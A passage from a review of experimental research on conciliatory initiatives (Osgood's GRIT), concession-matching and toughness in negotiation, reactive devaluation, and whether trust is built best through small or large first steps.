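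When partners did not meet until after they had chosen, 21 per cent of subjects cooperated. The rate was only slightly higher when they first sat together in silence for ten seconds. It was 43 per cent when they could talk for two minutes but could not make promises or say anything else that cooperating or defecting would turn into a lie. When they could say whatever they liked, 77 per cent cooperated, and most of those who promised to cooperate kept their word.

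He and colleagues attribute about 74 per cent of the 56-point increase to people recognizing whether their partner was likely to cooperate, and the rest to people feeling bound by their own promises. The share credited to recognition includes the 22 points from conversation without promises and more than half of the 34 points that appeared once promises were allowed. He and colleagues base this on what subjects said they expected their partners to do, so it is less certain than the cooperation rates.

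Recognition matters because many people will cooperate with someone they expect to cooperate, even when defecting would pay more. It also seems to affect people who look selfish. In a study by He and colleagues, subjects were classified as selfish or social by how they chose to divide money in a separate task. Selfish subjects cooperated much less than social ones when they had not met their partner, but the difference was much smaller or absent in the other groups. Lindskold's competitive subjects similarly responded to GRIT but not to silent cooperation.

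But two minutes of conversation convey far more than a GRIT player's note. Across experiments on social dilemmas, face-to-face discussion has raised cooperation by about 1.2 standard deviations on average, and written messages by a little under half a standard deviation. An initiator who can communicate only in writing has to rely more on his later conduct to show he is sincere.

### How much weight the experiments can bear

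The evidence on GRIT's separate parts comes largely from one laboratory. Betz compared GRIT with tit-for-tat at Kent State University, but he had earlier co-authored work with Lindskold, so his experiment is less independent than the change of university suggests. Pilisuk and Plous tested conciliatory strategies independently, but neither separated the effect of the announcement from that of the moves. A new laboratory could help the field considerably just by repeating the 1986 test of general and particular announcements with a few hundred people.

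The original groups were small. This is how many subjects each would have contained if the experimenters divided them equally:

| Experiment | Subjects | Groups | Subjects per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindskold and colleagues, 1976: retaliation | 60 | 4 | 15 |
| Lindskold, 1979: order of moves | 96 | 6 | 16 |
| Lindskold and Finch, 1981: wording | 48 | 3 | 16 |
| Lindskold and colleagues, 1983: disposition | 87 | 6 | 14 or 15 |

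In the 1979 experiment, about 48 people faced GRIT and 48 faced the control, enough to detect a difference of 0.4 standard deviations. These experiments were much less able to show that GRIT works equally well in all circumstances. GRIT's effect would have had to differ by about a full standard deviation between two orders of moves for the difference to be statistically significant. The same problem applies to comparing cooperators with competitors. GRIT could be considerably weaker when the initiator is exposed or the opponent is competitive, and these experiments would probably not have detected this.

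The 30-trial plan may also have favoured announcements. Ten erratic trials left subjects unsure what their opponent was doing, and a statement of intent can clear up that confusion. GRIT then ran for only ten trials, although Osgood expected an initiator to persist for a considerable period. In the last ten, every opponent cooperated unconditionally, so the experiment did not test whether GRIT would have kept working over a longer run.

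Subjects may also have guessed what the experimenters wanted. Someone who receives a note about cooperation during an experiment could easily conclude that he is supposed to cooperate, and Reychler found that such cues strongly affected how people treated a pacifist. But a note about a particular move contains much the same cue, and Lindskold, Han and Betz found that such notes did not work by themselves. Guessing may have inflated the effect of the general announcement, but it probably doesn't explain all of it.

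Pooling studies can help overcome small samples. *The Cooperation Databank* (Spadaro, Tiddi and colleagues, 2022) describes a public collection of 2,636 studies of cooperation, conducted between 1958 and 2017 with 356,283 participants. Users can select studies by the variables they tested, combine the results and check for publication bias. The paper does not give an estimate for GRIT. Producing one would mean combining only a few small experiments, many of them by the same people, and the databank does not rate studies for design flaws. It also omits the number of trials and blocks, because the coders did not agree closely enough on them. Users would have to check the original articles to find out whether GRIT's effect fades.

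Balliet, Spadaro and colleagues used the databank to compare early studies with recent ones, and report that the early studies had smaller samples, more men and more psychology students. Lindskold's experiments also had small samples, but they did not overrepresent men. The subjects were all women in 1976 and evenly split between men and women in 1979 and 1981.

A single small experiment can establish little. In 1968 Aranoff, Gahagan and Tedeschi studied how an opponent's strategy affected cooperation, though they did not test GRIT. The Cooperation Databank lists an effect of 0.58 standard deviations, based on 50 people. Using the variance listed there, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.24 to 1.40, so the strategy could have greatly increased cooperation, had no effect or slightly reduced it.

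## Do concessions pay when the parties are negotiating a deal?

Unlike a move in a prisoner's dilemma, which takes effect at once, an offer in a negotiation takes effect only when the other side accepts it. A seller who lowers his price from $12 to $10 has lost nothing yet, because the buyer can't take the goods without his consent. But negotiators usually keep their limits secret, so his concession gives the buyer a clue about how much further he might go.

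Druckman (1992), in *The Situational Levers of Negotiating Flexibility*, likens cooperating in the game to moving towards the other side's position in a negotiation, and defecting to holding one's own position and hoping the other side will come to it. The parallel does not hold when only one side holds out. A lone defector in the game always gains, but a negotiator who holds out alone may get better terms or no deal at all. A negotiating strategy therefore has to balance the chance of better terms against the risk of no deal.

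### One concession, two reactions

Suppose a buyer has offered $5 a ton for iron ore, and the seller has asked for $12 but privately hopes for $8.50. The buyer can pay at most $9, but the seller doesn't know this. The buyer now raises his offer to $7. The seller may decide that the buyer is desperate or rich, and raise his target to $10. Or he may decide that the buyer wants a fair deal and is close to his limit, and lower his target to $8. If the seller insists on $10, there is no deal. If he settles for $8, the buyer pays a dollar less than his limit.

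Osgood's proposal relies on the more generous reaction, but Siegel and Fouraker (1960) built a theory of bargaining on the greedier one. As MacMurray and Lawler explain in *Level-of-Aspiration Theory and Initial Stance in Bargaining* (1986), the theory holds that people who face a tough opponent lower their aspirations, and that people with lower aspirations concede more. According to this theory, a negotiator should therefore ask for a lot and concede little. The sociologist Otomar Bartos warned that although toughness improves the terms of an agreement, it makes reaching one less likely.

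MacMurray and Lawler tested the effect of a tough opening on 84 people who played the buyer of iron ore, starting from $5 against a seller's $12. A program played the seller. Over the first four rounds it came down by either $1 or $3, and from then on it matched whatever the buyer conceded. These are the averages per ton:

| | Tough opening | Soft opening |
|---|---|---|
| Seller's concessions, rounds 1–4 | $1.00 | $3.00 |
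| Buyers' concessions, rounds 1–4 | $1.11 | $1.76 |
| Buyers' concessions, all rounds | $2.99 | $2.48 |

Buyers at first conceded more to the soft seller, as Osgood would expect, but by the end they had conceded more to the tough one. Simple arithmetic can account for the final result, though it also fits Siegel and Fouraker. After four rounds, the tough seller was asking $11 and the average buyer was offering $6.11. The soft seller was asking $9, against an offer of $6.76. Since the program matched concessions from there, the two sides would meet halfway, at about $8.56 after a tough opening and $7.88 after a soft one. A buyer who wanted a deal had to concede 68 cents more to the tough seller, whether or not his aspirations had changed. MacMurray and Lawler themselves note that a tough stance must produce more yielding if the two sides are to agree.

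The seller still profits from the 68 cents. MacMurray and Lawler cite several earlier experiments in which a tough first offer drew larger concessions than a soft one, and say that the evidence for toughness is strongest at the start of a negotiation. If the toughness continues, opponents often see it as excessive and stop conceding. *The power and peril of first offers in negotiations*, a meta-analysis followed by two experiments with 2,121 participants, found that first offers brought both benefits and harm. Anger accounted for their effects on impasses and on how people felt about the negotiation. All these effects were smaller when the parties had more issues to settle.

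### Matching concessions

Komorita and Esser (1975), in *Frequency of Reciprocated Concessions in Bargaining*, compared four programmed opponents. One conceded whenever the subject did, one conceded at every opportunity, one never conceded, and one conceded only when the subject had not. Subjects conceded most often to the opponent who matched them, then to the one who always conceded, then to the one who did the opposite of what they did, and least often to the one who never conceded. Matching also ranked first in most of the prisoner's dilemma experiments.

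The result at the bottom of the ranking is more surprising, because the opponent who never moved drew fewer concessions than the contrary opponent, who rewarded subjects for standing firm and gave them nothing when they conceded. Komorita and Esser took this as evidence against the simple account that people repeat whatever earns them a reward. Complete refusal may also provoke retaliation, which would separately reduce concessions to the opponent who never moved. In a companion experiment, *Reciprocity and Concession Making in Bargaining* (1975), Esser and Komorita found that regular matching drew more concessions than an irregular pattern, even when the opponent gave up the same total amount.

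Negotiators' inferences about their opponent seem to matter. McGillicuddy, Pruitt and Syna (1984) had negotiators watch their future opponent bargain. Those who had seen him match concessions conceded more than those who had seen him concede rapidly or hardly at all. They also rated the matcher as stronger than the soft opponent and fairer than the tough one. In the iron ore example, the buyer's offer of $7 could look like weakness, but a concession clearly made in return for one from the other side is harder to read that way.

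Matching has the same weakness here as in the prisoner's dilemma, since two negotiators who each wait for the other to concede will stay where they are. W. Clay Hamner (1974) studied this situation in *Effects of Bargaining Strategy and Pressure to Reach Agreement in a Stalemated Negotiation* and found that tough bargaining made failure to agree more likely. Subjects he put under pressure to settle, with a shorter time limit and a 5 per cent penalty for each extra round, settled much sooner. *The Impact of Time Pressure in Negotiation* (1998), a meta-analysis, found that time pressure had weaker effects when the opponent was inflexible, so a deadline may do less to make the other side give in to a tough negotiator.

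### The price of holding out

Hamner's experiment and two similar ones had only 16 to 24 subjects in each condition. In two of them, a bargainer who returned smaller concessions, or returned them late, caused more impasses, but in the third there was no significant difference. Subjects in all three exchanged little more than numbers. Mertes, Kunz and Hüffmeier (2023), in *A Deep Dive Into Distributive Concession Making and the Likelihood of Impasses*, ran a larger and more realistic test in which 173 people each tried to buy a factory in an online chat, where they could argue as well as make offers. The seller was really an experimenter following a script.

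The buyer could build a new factory for €30 million, and the seller had another offer of €12 million, so any price in between was better for both than no deal. The bidding started at €11 million and €31 million. Over six rounds, the seller returned each of the buyer's concessions either in full or by only a quarter. The impasse rates below are the experimental results. The other two columns are rough estimates of the seller's gain over his €12 million alternative:

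| Seller's response to concessions | Talks ending in impasse | Gain from a deal (€ million) | Average gain, counting impasses |
|---|---|---|---|
| In full every time | 14.0% | at least 9 | at least 7.7 |
| In full three times, then by a quarter | 30.2% | about 11.7 | about 8.1 |
| By a quarter three times, then in full | 32.6% | about 12.4 | about 8.4 |
| By a quarter every time | 68.2% | at most 18 | at most 5.7 |

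If the two sides open at €11 million and €31 million and match each other's concessions, they meet at €21 million, which gives the seller at least €9 million. For the two mixed patterns, the estimate is the seller's opening price minus his average concession. It may be too high, because buyers who broke off the talks had probably received smaller concessions than those who reached a deal. The last row assumes that no buyer paid more than the €30 million it would cost him to build.

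Returning only a quarter of the buyer's concessions throughout was a mistake even for a seller who cared only about money. The best price he could hope for exceeded his alternative by twice as much as the matching seller's minimum did, but he lost more than two-thirds of his deals. Moderate toughness is harder to judge because, on these estimates, the sellers who matched half the time earned about as much as the one who always matched, though their talks failed more than twice as often.

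To test whether buyers walked away because the deal was worse or because the seller had broken the norm of returning favours, Mertes and colleagues compared the two mixed patterns, which gave away similar amounts. Buyers thought the seller more competitive when he began with the small concessions, but they were no more likely to reject the deal. Mertes and colleagues concluded that buyers walked away because of the lost value. The comparison does not fully settle this, because a seller who stops matching halfway through also breaks the norm, only later. Buyers who met that seller became angrier as the talks went on, while those whose seller began with the small concessions calmed down.

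Some features of the experiment probably raised the number of impasses. Buyers received €15 whether or not they reached a deal, so they lost no money by rejecting an insulting offer. The seller also stated the size of the two concessions side by side in every round, which made any imbalance obvious. People with real money at stake might accept a deal more often despite their anger. But a lopsided exchange may be just as obvious to a government whose public is watching the talks.

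### Unilateral initiatives at the bargaining table

Elizabeth Heger Boyle and Edward Lawler tested Osgood's idea in negotiations in *Resolving Conflict Through Explicit Bargaining* (1991). Their subjects exchanged offers and counteroffers over several rounds and could also punish each other. Unilateral initiatives drew larger concessions and less hostility than a strategy of reciprocity did. Retaliating in kind against punishment increased hostility at first but reduced it over time.

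This is consistent with Komorita and Esser's result. Boyle and Lawler were interested in parties who were already resisting each other, and a negotiator who only matches concessions has none to match when the opponent refuses to move. Patchen likewise reserved unilateral concessions for deadlocks.

Unlike the two-choice game, bargaining also lets an initiator retaliate without withdrawing his concessions. In Boyle and Lawler's setting, he could answer a punitive act with one of his own and keep his latest offer open, which is closer to what Osgood had in mind.

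An initiative can also help before the bargaining begins. In *Reaching for ripeness*, Barkat (2018) noted that researchers have paid little attention to what leads parties to negotiate, and studied how conciliatory acts affect their willingness to do so. In *GRIT as a Foundation for Integrative Bargaining*, Svenn Lindskold and Gyuseog Han (1988) considered GRIT as preparation for integrative bargaining, in which the parties look for terms that give both sides more than a simple compromise would.

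Trust is especially useful when the parties are negotiating a deal. Suppose early delivery is worth $100 to a buyer and would cost the seller $20. If they trade early delivery for a higher price, they have $80 to share. But the buyer has to reveal that early delivery matters to him, and a hostile seller could use this to charge him nearly the full $100. If the seller's earlier concessions have convinced the buyer that the seller is not trying to take everything, the buyer has less reason to hide what he wants.

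### Money, agreement and goodwill

Two meta-analyses give a wider view of how an opponent's strategy affects a negotiation. In *Determinants of Compromising Behavior in Negotiation*, Druckman (1993) combined more than 70 published comparisons to find out what makes people yield from their opening positions. The average effect, expressed as a correlation, was 0.31. The strongest influences, at 0.39, were whether bargainers had a competitive or cooperative outlook and whether they had prepared strategies beforehand instead of just studying the issues. The weakest, at 0.13, was the importance of the issue.

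Eight of the experiments compared tougher and softer opponents. Their correlations ranged from 0.10 to 0.54 and averaged about 0.33, or a difference of roughly 0.7 standard deviations. Hamner's stalemated negotiation was near the lower end, at 0.22 and 0.17 on two measures. The strongest effect came from an experiment in which subjects judged the opponent by his actual offers, and the weakest from one in which they only had reason to regard him as tough or soft. Druckman suggests that the clarity of the strategy explained the difference. If so, a concession that the other side might overlook or misread will have little effect.

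Druckman concluded that people stick to their positions when an opponent is clearly tough or exploitative, but his average correlation supports this less strongly than it appears to. He counted a correlation as positive when the result agreed with the hypothesis being tested, and supporters of toughness and of reciprocity predict opposite results. The average is therefore better evidence that an opponent's strategy matters than that softness works. Participants in Druckman's own simulated conference on industrial emissions reported that tough opponents made them more flexible and soft ones less so.

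The other meta-analysis, *Being tough or being nice?* (Hüffmeier, Freund and colleagues, 2014), combined 34 studies of negotiations in which one side's gain was the other's loss. Hard bargainers earned more, based on 135 effects, but soft bargaining left people feeling better about the negotiation and each other, based on 30 effects. The hard-line advantage was greatest when negotiators could see each other, when the opponent was male, when the instructions were to maximize one's own result, and when negotiators knew the range of possible agreements.

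Soft bargainers earned the most when they accurately matched the other side's concessions, which supports reciprocity over simple generosity. Softness did not win when an impasse was likely and costly, although Hüffmeier and colleagues had expected it to. This suggests that the danger of failure does not by itself make concessions profitable.

The economic advantage of toughness may be smaller than it appears in these studies. Mertes and colleagues point out that negotiation researchers often leave impasses out of the analysis, and that many experiments discourage them, for example by rewarding subjects for reaching agreement. If toughness raises the price of completed deals but prevents others, leaving out the impasses overstates its benefit. In the factory negotiation, the toughest seller would appear the most successful if one counted only the deals he closed.

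Rivals who must deal with each other again also have to consider how toughness damages goodwill. Suppose hard bargaining earns 12 units from one deal but angers the other side so much that a second deal has only a 40 per cent chance of success. Softer bargaining earns 9 units and leaves that chance at 80 per cent. If the terms stay the same, the hard bargainer can expect 16.8 units from the two deals and the soft one 16.2. With a third deal at the same odds, the soft bargainer can expect more, 23.4 units against 21.6. Most of the experiments ended after one negotiation, so they could measure the resentment but not its effect on later deals.

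### When the offer loses value because a rival made it

Both sides can count the dollars in a price concession, but in a dispute over weapons or territory, each side has to judge what a concession is worth. That can lead to reactive devaluation, the tendency to value an offer less because it comes from a rival. Constance Stillinger, Lee Ross and colleagues described it in *The "Reactive Devaluation" Barrier to Conflict Resolution* (1991).

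In one experiment, they asked pedestrians in the San Francisco Bay Area about a plan for deep cuts in American and Soviet nuclear weapons. Among those told that President Reagan had proposed it, 90 per cent thought it favoured the United States or treated both sides equally. The figure was 80 per cent among those told it came from unnamed policy analysts, and only 44 per cent among those told it came from the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev.

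Some of this suspicion is reasonable, because a rival chooses proposals that suit him. Suppose half of all plausible plans contain a hidden disadvantage for a negotiator's side, and the rival is twice as likely to propose one of those as a fair one. Once he proposes a plan, the chance that it contains a hidden disadvantage rises from one-half to two-thirds. The pedestrians may have been reasoning this way, so their answers do not prove bias.

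Another experiment used a dispute at Stanford University, where students wanted the university to sell its shares in companies that did business in apartheid South Africa. Stillinger, Ross and colleagues described two compromises. The university could immediately sell its shares in certain companies, or it could set a deadline and sell everything if South Africa had not reformed within two years. When students heard that the university was about to adopt the deadline plan, 85 per cent thought immediate partial sales would be the bigger concession. When they heard that it was about to adopt partial sales, only 40 per cent thought so. When they had no hint of what the university would do, 69 per cent thought so.

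Each plan therefore seemed a smaller concession once the university offered it. Students might still have reasoned that the university would pick whichever plan cost it less. But people also tend to want what they can't have, and may take for granted what an opponent has already conceded. Either way, a negotiator gets less credit for a concession than he would have expected from asking people about it beforehand.

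Ifat Maoz, Andrew Ward, Michael Katz and Lee Ross (2002) found the effect in a violent and continuing conflict. In *Reactive Devaluation of an "Israeli" vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal*, they showed Israeli Jews a real proposal by the Israeli government. Those who believed it came from the Palestinians rated it less favourably than those who knew it came from their own side. Here the suspicion misled them, because the proposal was their own government's. The study supports the earlier findings in a different country, but is not fully independent of them because Ross worked on both.

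Because of reactive devaluation, two sides who both sincerely try to match each other's concessions could each conclude that the other is cheating. Suppose each values the other's concessions at half of what they are worth to the giver. If one side makes a concession worth 10 units, the other sees it as worth 5 and returns a concession that it considers worth 5. The first side sees only 2.5, a quarter of what it gave. In the factory negotiation, 68 per cent of talks ended in an impasse when the seller returned a quarter of every concession.

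This limits GRIT as well. A small first step is safest for the initiator, but the other side need only discount it slightly to dismiss it as a gesture. An initiator who waits for a response he considers equal may wait forever. Continuing for some time without a response, as Osgood advised, gives the other side more evidence that the concessions are real, but the initiator loses more if the other side is just taking them without giving anything back.

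In the nuclear survey, 80 per cent approved of the plan when it seemed to come from neutral analysts, nearly twice as many as when the same plan came from Gorbachev. A mediator could therefore protect a concession from much of the suspicion by presenting it as his own idea, but it would then do less to show that the rival himself wants peace, which is part of the purpose of a unilateral initiative. An initiator who wants the credit can instead ask the other side what it values and choose a concession from its list. That makes it harder for the other side to claim that the concession was worthless, and it gives the initiator a less self-serving reason for having chosen it. He can also choose steps whose value the other side can measure for itself, such as destroying weapons that it can count, so that less depends on its opinion of him.

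## Does it help to start small?

Osgood's small steps limit what an initiator can lose, and each one that the rival returns makes the next seem less risky. But small steps are also safe for a hostile rival, so they may reveal very little about the side that takes them. Such a rival may take a few to draw out a larger concession, which he then exploits.

### What a cheap concession reveals

Kydd's *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) developed a theory of when concessions can reassure a suspicious rival. The theory relies on costly signals, which reveal something about a player's intentions because a hostile player would lose too much by sending them. Kydd concluded that trustworthy players can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation.

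Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a rival is trustworthy, as if the rival were drawn at random from 100 trustworthy rivals and 100 hostile ones. All the trustworthy rivals would make a certain small concession, but so would 90 of the hostile ones. Seeing that concession raises the chance that the rival is trustworthy to only 100 in 190, or about 53 per cent. If the observer instead sees a large concession that all the trustworthy rivals but only 10 of the hostile ones would make, the chance rises to 100 in 110, or about 91 per cent.

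The large step looks much better here only because every trustworthy rival is willing to take it. If 70 of them were too afraid, the large concession would come from 30 trustworthy rivals and 10 hostile ones, and seeing it would raise the observer's trust to 75 per cent. But he would trust the 70 who made no concession slightly less than before, at 44 per cent.

Many small steps can in principle be as convincing as the single large concession. It would take about 22 in a row if a hostile rival had a 90 per cent chance of taking each one, independently of the others. But a hostile rival waiting for a bigger prize will not decide on each step separately. If the first step was worth faking, the next 21 probably are too, so the observer learns almost nothing more until the steps become large enough to tempt the rival to stop pretending.

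Yamagishi, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Moral Bargain Hunters Purchase Moral Righteousness When it is Cheap*, measured how often selfish people make cheap concessions. Residents of suburban Tokyo played several prisoner's dilemmas with different partners. In each, they could keep a sum of money or give it to the partner, who received double. Yamagishi and colleagues compared people who had given everything in a separate one-off game for 1,000 yen with people who had given nothing:

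| Amount at stake | Gave everything in the separate game | Gave nothing in the separate game |
|---|---|---|
| 300 yen | 90.0% cooperated | 71.5% cooperated |
| 800 yen | 90.0% | 49.0% |
| 1,500 yen | 82.5% | 24.5% |

If an observer initially thought a player was equally likely to come from either group, seeing him cooperate for 300 yen would raise the chance that he was a full cooperator to only 56 per cent, compared with 77 per cent if he cooperated for 1,500 yen.

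Most of these people were probably sincere. Cooperation also fell as the stakes rose among players who already knew that their partner had cooperated, so fear of exploitation can't explain the pattern. Yamagishi and colleagues concluded that people like to think of themselves as moral and act morally when little is at stake. So a small concession can be sincere but poorly predict what the same person will do when more is at stake. But the effect of stakes varies between experiments. In *Trust among Strangers*, Ho and Weigelt (2004) found that people became more trusting and more trustworthy when the stakes were larger.

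A concession also has to be a bigger sacrifice for a hostile player than for a trustworthy one, or it will not help others tell them apart. In *Real-effort and Communication* (Bradley, 2024), some promises took more effort to send than others. People more often trusted senders whose promises took more effort, but those senders were not significantly more trustworthy. Players can put in effort whatever they intend to do afterwards. Giving up a chance to exploit someone is a better signal because a player who wants to exploit people gives up more by doing so.

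### How large the first step should be

Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, set out a two-round version of Kydd's model and tested it in the laboratory. A trustworthy player prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting the other player, and a hostile player has the opposite preference:

| Outcome for a player | If he is trustworthy | If he is hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 1 |
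| Only the other cooperates | 1 | 2 |
| Both defect | 0 | 0 |
| Only he cooperates | −1 | −1 |

The second round has these payoffs, and the first has the same payoffs multiplied by α. When α is 0.2, the first round is a fifth as important as the second. Each player knows his own type and the chance, *t*, that the other is trustworthy.

Suppose trustworthy players cooperate in the second round only with someone who cooperated in the first. A hostile player who cooperates in the first round gives up α units whatever the other player does. He gets α instead of 2α from a cooperator, and −α instead of 0 from a defector. In return, he has a chance *t* of meeting a trustworthy player whom he can exploit for 2 units in the second round. He will therefore pretend to be trustworthy if α is less than 2*t*.

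If hostile players do not pretend, a trustworthy player who cooperates in the first round gains α when the other is trustworthy and loses α when the other is hostile. He also has a chance *t* of earning 2 units from mutual cooperation in the second round. Cooperating is worthwhile if

2*t* + *t*α − (1 − *t*)α ≥ 0.

When *t* is below one-half, this means that α can be at most 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*). The first step has to fall between the two limits:

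| Chance that the other is trustworthy | Smallest step a hostile player will not fake | Largest step a trustworthy player will risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 25% | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 33% | 0.67 | 2.00 |

In Kydd's theory, the upper limit is always above the lower one, so some suitable first step exists however little the players trust each other. But at 10 per cent trust, the first step has to be worth between 20 and 25 per cent of the second, and an initiator who slightly misjudges the other side's trust or payoffs will miss that range.

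Yoder and Haynes had 321 subjects, almost all undergraduates, play 24 to 43 of these games with randomly chosen partners. The computer assigned each player trustworthy or hostile payoffs and told him the chance that his partner was trustworthy, which was one-third, one-half or two-thirds. The value of α ranged from 0.2 to 2.

As Kydd's theory implies, larger first steps were better evidence that a player was trustworthy. Trustworthy players made fewer than 60 per cent of the cooperative first moves at the smallest stakes and nearly 85 per cent at the largest. But they were less willing to cooperate when the first-round stakes were high. Pairs of trustworthy players were therefore most likely to end up cooperating when the first round had medium stakes.

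Even then, trustworthy pairs usually failed to cooperate in the second round. Averaged over the three levels of trust, their cooperation rate peaked at just over 40 per cent, at α = 0.6. When the chance of a trustworthy partner was one-third, 60 to 80 per cent of these pairs failed to cooperate at stakes between 0.4 and 1. In theory, all of them should have cooperated at stakes of 0.8 and 1.

Excessive suspicion seems to have been part of the problem. Trustworthy players defected 43 per cent of the time in situations where cooperating first would have earned them more on average. In one of these, with a two-thirds chance of a trustworthy partner and α = 0.6, players could expect to earn 91 cents by cooperating first and 65 cents by defecting. The defectors guessed their partner's type correctly 65 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for the cooperators. Some may have defected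 because they disliked risk, but that would not explain their poorer guesses.

*Building rational cooperation on their own* (Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson, 2018) used a different method and found a similar size for the first step. Each pair played a prisoner's dilemma twice, with a fixed total at stake across the two stages. A player could keep his tokens or give his partner three times as many. In five sessions, each with 22 subjects, the computer varied the share of the total reserved for the second stage. Pairs earned the most when that share was about 64 per cent, which made the first stage a little over half as large as the second.

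Everyone in this experiment could earn more by defecting, but some people will cooperate if they think their partner is likely enough to do the same. Moving money to the second stage makes it safer to cooperate in the first, but it also makes first-stage cooperation less informative and second-stage defection more tempting. These effects balanced when the first stage was much larger than a token gesture. With more than two stages, a player could presumably start smaller, because he could also learn about his partner from later stages.

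### Raising the stakes

Biologists have proposed a strategy for longer relationships called "raise the stakes", in which a player starts with the smallest possible investment and adds a little whenever their partner matches or exceeds it. Roberts and Renwick (2003), in *The development of cooperative relationships*, tested whether people do this. Their subjects gave more over successive rounds when their partners returned the investment, but they started well above the minimum.

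An opening that generous could leave people vulnerable to a partner who always gives slightly less than they do. Van den Bergh and Dewitte tested this with 57 students in *The robustness of the "Raise-The-Stakes" strategy*. In each of ten rounds, students received 10 coins that they could keep or donate to a partner, who received two coins for every one donated. The partner was really a program that gave 6 coins in the first round and then either matched the student's last donation or gave one coin less.

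Students gradually gave more to the program that matched them and less to the one that undercut them. They earned an average of 162.6 coins with the matcher and 131.9 with the undercutter. Two players who always gave everything would have earned 200 coins each, and two who gave nothing would have earned 100. The students' generous start did not leave them behind the undercutting program, which earned only 131.1 coins. They lowered their donations step by step, which limited their losses without ending cooperation at once.

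In half of the games, the computer warned students that it might transmit some choices incorrectly. In those games, they were less willing to raise their donations, although no mistakes occurred. Fudenberg and colleagues had found that people forgive more when moves can go wrong, but it is easier to forgive a possible accident than to risk more money when one may happen. If the other side might misread an initiator's steps, the stakes will probably rise slowly.

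These experiments show that people can build cooperation gradually, but they did not test whether a single large step would have worked better. *Incremental Approaches to Establishing Trust* (Kurzban, Rigdon and Wilson, 2008) compared conditions in which an investor could make a series of increasing investments in a partner, make only decreasing ones, choose any amount each time, or invest only once. Repeated investment produced more cooperation than a single investment, but the results were otherwise mixed. Investors who were free to choose seemed to prefer building trust gradually.

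*One Step at a Time* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) found a clearer advantage for gradual steps. Subjects played in groups where a contribution paid off only if every member contributed. The stakes were high from the start for some groups, jumped from low to high for others, and rose gradually for the rest. Once the stakes were high, the groups whose stakes had risen gradually coordinated most successfully.

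The groups that jumped had also started low, so starting low was not enough. Ye and colleagues found support for the idea that people learn from each round how likely the others are to contribute. After a small increase, that experience is still relevant, but a large jump may make everyone wonder whether the others will hesitate. Slight doubts matter a great deal in such a group, because if each of three other members is 90 per cent likely to contribute, the chance that all three do is only 73 per cent.

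In this kind of game, a member has nothing to gain by holding back when everyone else contributes. The main obstacle is fear, so it matters little that a hostile player could fake the early steps. The result is better evidence about rivals in a perceptual dilemma, who both prefer to disarm together, than about rivals who want to exploit each other.

### When small steps cost too much

Starting small delays the larger gains from cooperation. *Building trust* (Kartal, Müller and Tremewan, 2021) compared two versions of a repeated game with 684 students to find out when the delay is worthwhile. A sender decided whether to trust a receiver, who could then return the trust or betray it. In one version the sender could choose low, medium or high trust, and in the other only high trust or none. After each round there was a three-quarters chance of another.

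With the standard payoffs, a sender earned 24 points in a round by not trusting. If he trusted fully, he earned 56 when the receiver reciprocated and nothing when the receiver betrayed him. Over a whole game, a sender who never trusted could expect 96 points. One who trusted fully until betrayed could expect 224 with a trustworthy receiver and 72 with one who betrayed him in the first round. Full trust therefore gave a higher expected score if the chance of a trustworthy receiver was more than (96 − 72)/(224 − 72), or about 16 per cent.

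Kartal and colleagues then made trust riskier in three ways. The last two columns show how much of the possible gain from cooperation the pairs achieved:

| Version | Chance of a trustworthy receiver at which full trust pays | Small steps allowed | All or nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard payoffs | 16% | 33% | 46% |
| Betrayal costs more | 26% | 27% | 31% |
| Returned trust earns less | 33% | 38% | 38% |
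| Returned trust earns less, and three of eight receivers always betray | 33% | 13% | 1% |

The differences in the two middle rows could easily be due to chance. Small steps reduced the joint gain in the safest version and increased it in the most dangerous one. When full trust was a reasonable gamble, most senders without a smaller option chose it, and the pair began earning the full benefit immediately. When three receivers in eight were certain to betray them, few senders would risk full trust, so small steps were the only practical way to begin.

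For an individual sender, a small opening was still sensible in the standard version. Receivers returned low trust 64 per cent of the time in the first round, medium trust 39 per cent and high trust 33 per cent. At those rates, opening with low trust earned a sender about 3.7 points more in that round than not trusting at all. Medium trust earned about half a point more, and high trust lost 5.3 points. These figures exclude later rounds, where high trust could be worthwhile, but they show why a cautious sender might prefer a different opening from the one that suits the pair as a whole.

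Even where small steps helped, senders did not profit. In the most dangerous version, senders who could take small steps earned about the same as if they had never trusted anyone, while those with only the all-or-nothing choice lost money. Receivers kept nearly all the gain. Similarly, in the experiment *Building Trust*, receivers who made the first concession by giving a gift got larger investments, but not enough to cover the cost of the gift. A side that starts small may reduce its losses and improve the relationship without recovering what it gave.

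Receivers in Kartal and colleagues' experiment also tended to be more trustworthy when the sender had no small steps available, possibly because a small step can look like a lack of trust. But a large concession may earn more credit if the rival knows that the initiator could have made a smaller one. In *Investment Choice Architecture in Trust Games* (Gómez-Miñambres, Schniter and Shields, 2019), an investor with $10 could send money to a partner, who received triple the amount and could return any part of it. Investors who sent everything got back $13.00 on average if they could have sent less, but only $10.03 if their only alternative was to send nothing.

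Building trust gradually also takes time. If both players know that the relationship will soon end, raising the stakes makes betrayal more tempting just as the reward for continued cooperation is shrinking. Kartal and colleagues cite an experiment with a fixed number of rounds in which successful relationships between employers and workers began with high wages and high effort. Starting small is most useful when neither side trusts the other enough to risk a large step and enough time remains to benefit from the trust they build. If both sides already trust each other moderately, or have little time, one substantial step is likely to work better.

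### Letting the players choose the sequence

Osgood let the initiator decide the size and order of the steps. To test whether people choose well, Andreoni and colleagues let players in three further sessions divide the stakes between the two stages. Each player in a pair proposed a division, and the computer used one of the proposals without revealing whose it was.

Many players began by putting most of the money in the first stage, but learned to save more for the second. In the sessions with 20 games, the share of players who saved, on average, more than half for the second stage rose from 36 per cent in the first six games to 54 per cent in the last six. In a session with 40 games, it rose from 45 to 64 per cent.

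Players also seemed to cooperate more when they chose the division themselves. In the last ten of 20 games, pairs with a fairly even division (40 to 60 per cent in the second stage) earned about 19 per cent more when a player had chosen it than when the computer had. Choosing brought no such benefit when the division was lopsided. Some of the pairs with a fairly even division put slightly more into the first stage, so the result is about balanced stakes in general rather than starting small.

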